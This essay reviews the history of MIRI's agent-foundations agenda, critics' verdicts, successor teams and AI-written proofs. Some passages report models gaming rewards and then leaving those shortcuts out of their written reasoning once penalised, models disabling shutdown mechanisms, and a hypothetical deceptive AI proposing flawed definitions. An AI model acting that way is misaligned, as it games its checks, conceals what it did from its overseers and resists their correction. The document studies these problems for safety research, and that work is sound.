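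In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained models to write solutions that a small verifier could check. Elasky and colleagues note that this method is meant to produce readable reasoning more than true conclusions. Readable reasoning makes mistakes easier to find, which is a large part of what informed oversight requires. But it works best for problems whose solutions people can break into checkable steps.

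### Written reasoning as a report

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is the closest thing in use to Christiano's report, because an overseer can check it for reasoning about cheating. Its usefulness depends on whether training encourages the model to leave things out.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Together, these figures suggest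 that unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. This is an example of the difficulty Taylor and colleagues described in 2016, because the model lost reward for an informative report. Google therefore does not deliberately penalise what its models write in their reasoning. That removes one incentive to hide information, but it does not ensure that the reasoning is complete.

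Models may also come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Astra model does this to a limited extent, using a technique called recurrent depth. According to the report, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research fears that developers will extend the technique until models write down almost none of their reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that preserving readable reasoning is a core goal of the company's research.

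An overseer can also look inside the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this kind of cheating and that probes can detect it while the model is running. Such probes could catch shortcuts that the written reasoning omits. But if developers trained a model to avoid triggering the probes, it might learn to hide the signal too, as Google's model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

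### Rulings

- *Robust Human Imitation* is partly solved, because next-word prediction rewards closer imitation and Cohen and colleagues prove that a cautious imitator can keep bad events unlikely, but their proof assumes that the imitator's hypotheses include the person's true policy, and no such guarantee covers language models.
- *Informed Oversight* is partly solved, because debate provably lets a limited judge reward correct answers when the arguments are stable and the systems can answer every smaller claim, but trained debaters still exploit real judges, and no known form of report reveals every kind of hidden misbehaviour.

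## Why MIRI moved on and how the record has been read

Most of the work on imitation and oversight came from outside MIRI, and much of it appeared after MIRI had moved on from both of its lists of research problems.

### From two lists to unpublished research

In July 2016 MIRI announced that it would spend half its time on each agenda, but that plan lasted less than a year. In 2017 it started a third programme. When MIRI described its history in 2024, it went from the first agenda to the third programme without mentioning the second agenda.

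Work on the first agenda continued for longer. In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency*, a series of illustrated posts that regrouped most of the 2014 problems under four difficulties facing an agent inside its world.

| Heading in *Embedded Agency* | Difficulty | Problems from the 2014 list |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | The agent has no clear boundary with its environment | Theory of Counterfactuals, Logical Counterfactuals |
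| Embedded world-models | The agent is smaller than the world it models | Naturalized Induction, Ontology Identification, Multi-Level World-Models, Impossible Possibilities, Logical Priors |
| Robust delegation | The agent must reason about itself and its successors | Vingean Reflection, Löbian Obstacle, Corrigibility, Utility Indifference, Operator Modeling |
| Subsystem alignment | The agent's parts may work at cross purposes | None |

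The last heading was new and covers, for example, cases where a search process inside an agent develops its own goals. The scheme has no separate headings for Domesticity, Ambiguity Identification or Normative Uncertainty.

The third programme used very different methods. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares explained that the institute was writing software to test its ideas. It wanted new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through small repeated adjustments. It also hoped to use good engineers, since its earlier research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI kept the technical details private, and by default it no longer published new research.

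Soares also reported a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Nobody outside MIRI can check an unpublished solution, so it can't be used to judge whether the Löbian obstacle has been solved.

In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research programme it had begun in 2017 to end soon. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. His judgement covered only the 2017 programme, though people sometimes read it as a verdict on the 2014 agenda. MIRI's favourite public work of 2020 was Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, both of which address problems from that agenda.

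In early 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, and it had found politicians and the public more willing to listen since the release of ChatGPT. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a note to the announcement because she thought the institute had the most to offer in research.

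The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to *MIRI updates*, MIRI's leaders considered sponsoring it as an independent group but decided to part ways. One reader asked why an organisation that wants a pause would not support research to use the extra time. The reply was that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular.

### Who carries on

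A network called AFFINE then applied for funding on behalf of several former members but received relatively little. In 2026 Demski, Garrabrant and Eisenstat formed a new team with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni at Resolution, a nonprofit in Berkeley. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that they are studying how minds form concepts, when agents can trust each other, and how to give game theory better foundations. The first project continues Eisenstat's *Condensation*, and the second continues the work on tiling.

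Resolution launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Its founders came from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Irving, one of the inventors of debate, is its chief scientist. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, whose reviewers had been unimpressed by the first agenda.

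By comparison, MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. But agent foundations is only one part of the research that the new grant funds, which also includes debate and learning theory.

Other researchers continue similar work under different names. Kosoy calls her programme the *learning-theoretic agenda*, and Wentworth's research on natural latents belongs to a field called *natural abstractions*. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, aims for precise definitions of safety, mechanisms with provable guarantees and proofs of what is impossible. Its founders come from cryptography and other fields, but their aims are close to the standard that Soares and Fallenstein set in 2014.

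### What the critics got right

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review drew on four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts. One outside reviewer liked the general area but thought MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another noted that algorithms which list all proofs take exponential time. Soares replied that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms and that its best results came from "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

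The reviewers were also unlucky in their timing. One of the papers they assessed, *Inductive Coherence*, gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships. A second MIRI paper showed how to learn statistical patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. Soares agreed that neither result was very interesting alone, but attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which MIRI published the same month. This is a good defence of the research itself, but it doesn't resolve the reviewers' main doubt about whether such results would ever apply to practical AI.

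Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, made a fuller case in 2017. He considered what MIRI called *highly reliable agent design*, which covers roughly the agenda's first four topics. His estimates were:

- about 25% that this kind of theory would apply to advanced AI systems;
- about 20% that a mature theory would significantly help people to build aligned systems, if they did little other alignment research;
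- about 10% that it would significantly help once one allowed for that other research.

Dewey had found no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning, such as AIXI, had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system. Few AI researchers supported the programme, though he admitted that this was imperfect evidence against it, since few philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory and he still thought it was good philosophy. He also thought a 10% chance justified some funding, because hardly anyone else would pay for the work.

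His doubts about applicability have held up well. The most capable systems are neural networks, and nobody designs them from a theory of ideal agents. In 2016 Soares thought that basic research could influence which kind of powerful AI came first. The most direct test of that belief was MIRI's failed attempt to develop an alternative to gradient descent.

Dewey's preferred alternative has done less well than its popularity suggests. He was about 75% confident that other research, especially *learning to reason from humans*, was more promising than MIRI's. In this approach, people train a system to reason as they do, or in ways they approve of, and to consult them in unfamiliar situations. Training on human feedback did become what Resolution calls "today's primary alignment technique", and it produced assistants that usually do what people mean.

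But Dewey expected safety to come from the reasoning itself, because a very harmful decision would require a series of steps that people had endorsed. Developers now get much of their models' reasoning ability by rewarding correct answers, and Google deliberately does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues found in their tests that training models to reason also made them worse at recognising when they should not answer. Dewey therefore correctly predicted what developers would find useful but overestimated how much assurance it would give them. Irving, who helped establish training on human feedback, now argues with Resolution's other founders that the leading laboratories' methods work but do not show when they will fail.

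### Real problems and too little time

MIRI's leaders can point to recent experiments as evidence that the problems were real. Language models have disabled shutdown mechanisms to finish their tasks, and Google's model stopped mentioning shortcuts when it lost reward for mentioning them. MIRI had described incentives of this kind before any general-purpose AI system could act on them.

They can also say that very few people had worked on the theory. Garrabrant estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over a decade, or roughly forty person-years of work. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that human-level general AI was nine years away. Anyone who believed that forecast could reasonably give up slow research to try to gain time.

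Lack of time is only part of the explanation. In 2020 Soares thought the theory behind the new programme might be flawed, and by 2024 MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in agent foundations in particular. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe that people should find ways to raise their intelligence before attempting technical alignment. Their objection is about the difficulty of the problem, so a few more years would not resolve it. In an August 2026 debate, transcribed in gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving strongly disagreed.

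A reader of the 2024 announcement gave another reason for optimism, arguing that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches, many from similar assumptions, and that scientific breakthroughs such as Einstein's have often come suddenly. Because so few people had tried, the slow progress is only weak evidence that the problems are unsolvable. But the small number of people gives no reason to think that a breakthrough was close.

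### One subject or several

Some researchers who continue the work think it is more unified than the changes of programme suggest. In a 2021 discussion, Garrabrant divided MIRI's work on agency into three periods, led by Yudkowsky until 2013, Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016 and himself from 2017. The researchers changed almost completely between periods, and the emphasis moved from reflection to embeddedness and then to abstraction, but he thinks they were all studying agency in general. On this account, MIRI used agents that search for proofs because it could prove things about them, not because it expected AI to work that way. As Garrabrant remembers it, *Embedded Agency* did not mention AI until a colleague edited it.

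Wentworth disagreed about the history. He thought MIRI had mostly studied particular obstacles, especially self-reference, so its slow progress was weak evidence that a general theory of agency is hard to find. Garrabrant replied that Wentworth should give MIRI's record at least as much weight as he would if MIRI had spent half as long on Wentworth's own programme. The two largely agreed about what to do next, but their disagreement affects whether the decade of work is seen as a search for a general theory that found little or as work partly spent on side problems.

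Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of intelligent agents in general. She argues that any basic question about agency bears on alignment, even if nobody can name a specific failure that the answer would prevent. One product is *Physicalist Superimitation*, a proposed design, based on infra-Bayesian physicalism, for an AI that would learn its user's values and act on them. In 2023 she thought progress was good for the hours people had put in, but that most of the work remained. She was fairly optimistic about finding a solution but much less sure that it would come in time.

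In 2018, MIRI defended its work as a search for *deconfusion*, which Soares described as being able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. On this view, a result can succeed even if nobody builds anything from it. Logical induction, for example, helps to explain why people say "probably" about mathematics. This account fits what the researchers wrote at the time better than the common belief that they were designing an AI out of theorem provers. But deconfusion is hard to measure, and Soares conceded that people had to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

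### Has anyone used the results?

Resolution's founders write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. The closest cases support them:

- Best-of-n sampling obeys the same limit on hidden costs as a quantilizer. But developers use it because it finds better answers, and they don't need Taylor's theorem to run it.
- Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, which is much of what MIRI meant by corrigibility. The training does not rely on utility indifference or on any of the later theorems.
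- Kenton and colleagues trained a recent Gemini model with a critic, but in an experiment rather than a product, and the method comes from the literature on debate.

People use some of MIRI's concepts, but no known deployed system depends on a theorem that answers one of the listed questions. This is strong evidence for Dewey's doubts about applicability. It is weaker evidence against the value of deconfusion, since researchers now routinely test whether models resist shutdown, a question MIRI helped make precise.

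### Handing the remaining problems to AI

Long before AI could prove major theorems, Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they thought people could not safely delegate to an AI. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s (Scott Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026). A few months earlier, an OpenAI model had solved ten problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost under $2,000, but notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many other attempts had failed.

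Computer-checked proofs also remove part of the original worry. If a program such as Lean accepts a proof, it doesn't matter whether the AI that wrote it was honest. People only have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

AI has contributed to work on the listed problems. GPT 5.6 Sol found the gap in Critch's theorem about programs that cooperate, and Claude models wrote most of the computer-checked proof of a bounded version. In related mathematics, *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) includes a formal proof of one of Kosoy's results. Its human author chose the questions, and AI agents found the constructions and proofs.

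Resolution has tried this on a larger scale, as Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 478*. One of Resolution's researchers worked with AI agents on a 112-page plan for formalising the resolution of singularities, a known theorem that is useful for studying how neural networks generalise. The agents then wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000.

Researchers could ask an AI today about some of the remaining questions, such as how long the proofs in Löb's theorem must be, whether joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions, or whether Demski and colleagues' conjecture about tiling is true. They would have to define logical counterfactuals, conservative concepts and harmless side effects before asking for proofs about them.

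Mathematicians face a mild form of the same difficulty. Paul Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each before listing it (Quanta Magazine, 2026). If Bloom chose badly, somebody would solve a less interesting problem, whereas a bad definition of "low impact" could lead people to trust a dangerous system.

AI could still help find definitions. Someone who proposed a definition of logical counterfactuals could have an AI quickly work out its consequences for the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly tested their criterion for logical inductors by checking which desired properties followed from it. But such tests cover only the cases people think of. A deceptive AI could propose a definition that passes them and fails elsewhere, so the 2014 objection to delegation still applies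 to definitions.

Even an honest AI makes mistakes, and Resolution warns that some are very hard to catch when the work depends on research taste instead of proof. Gillen is unsure how much AI will speed up the new team's research. He thinks the research is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety work.
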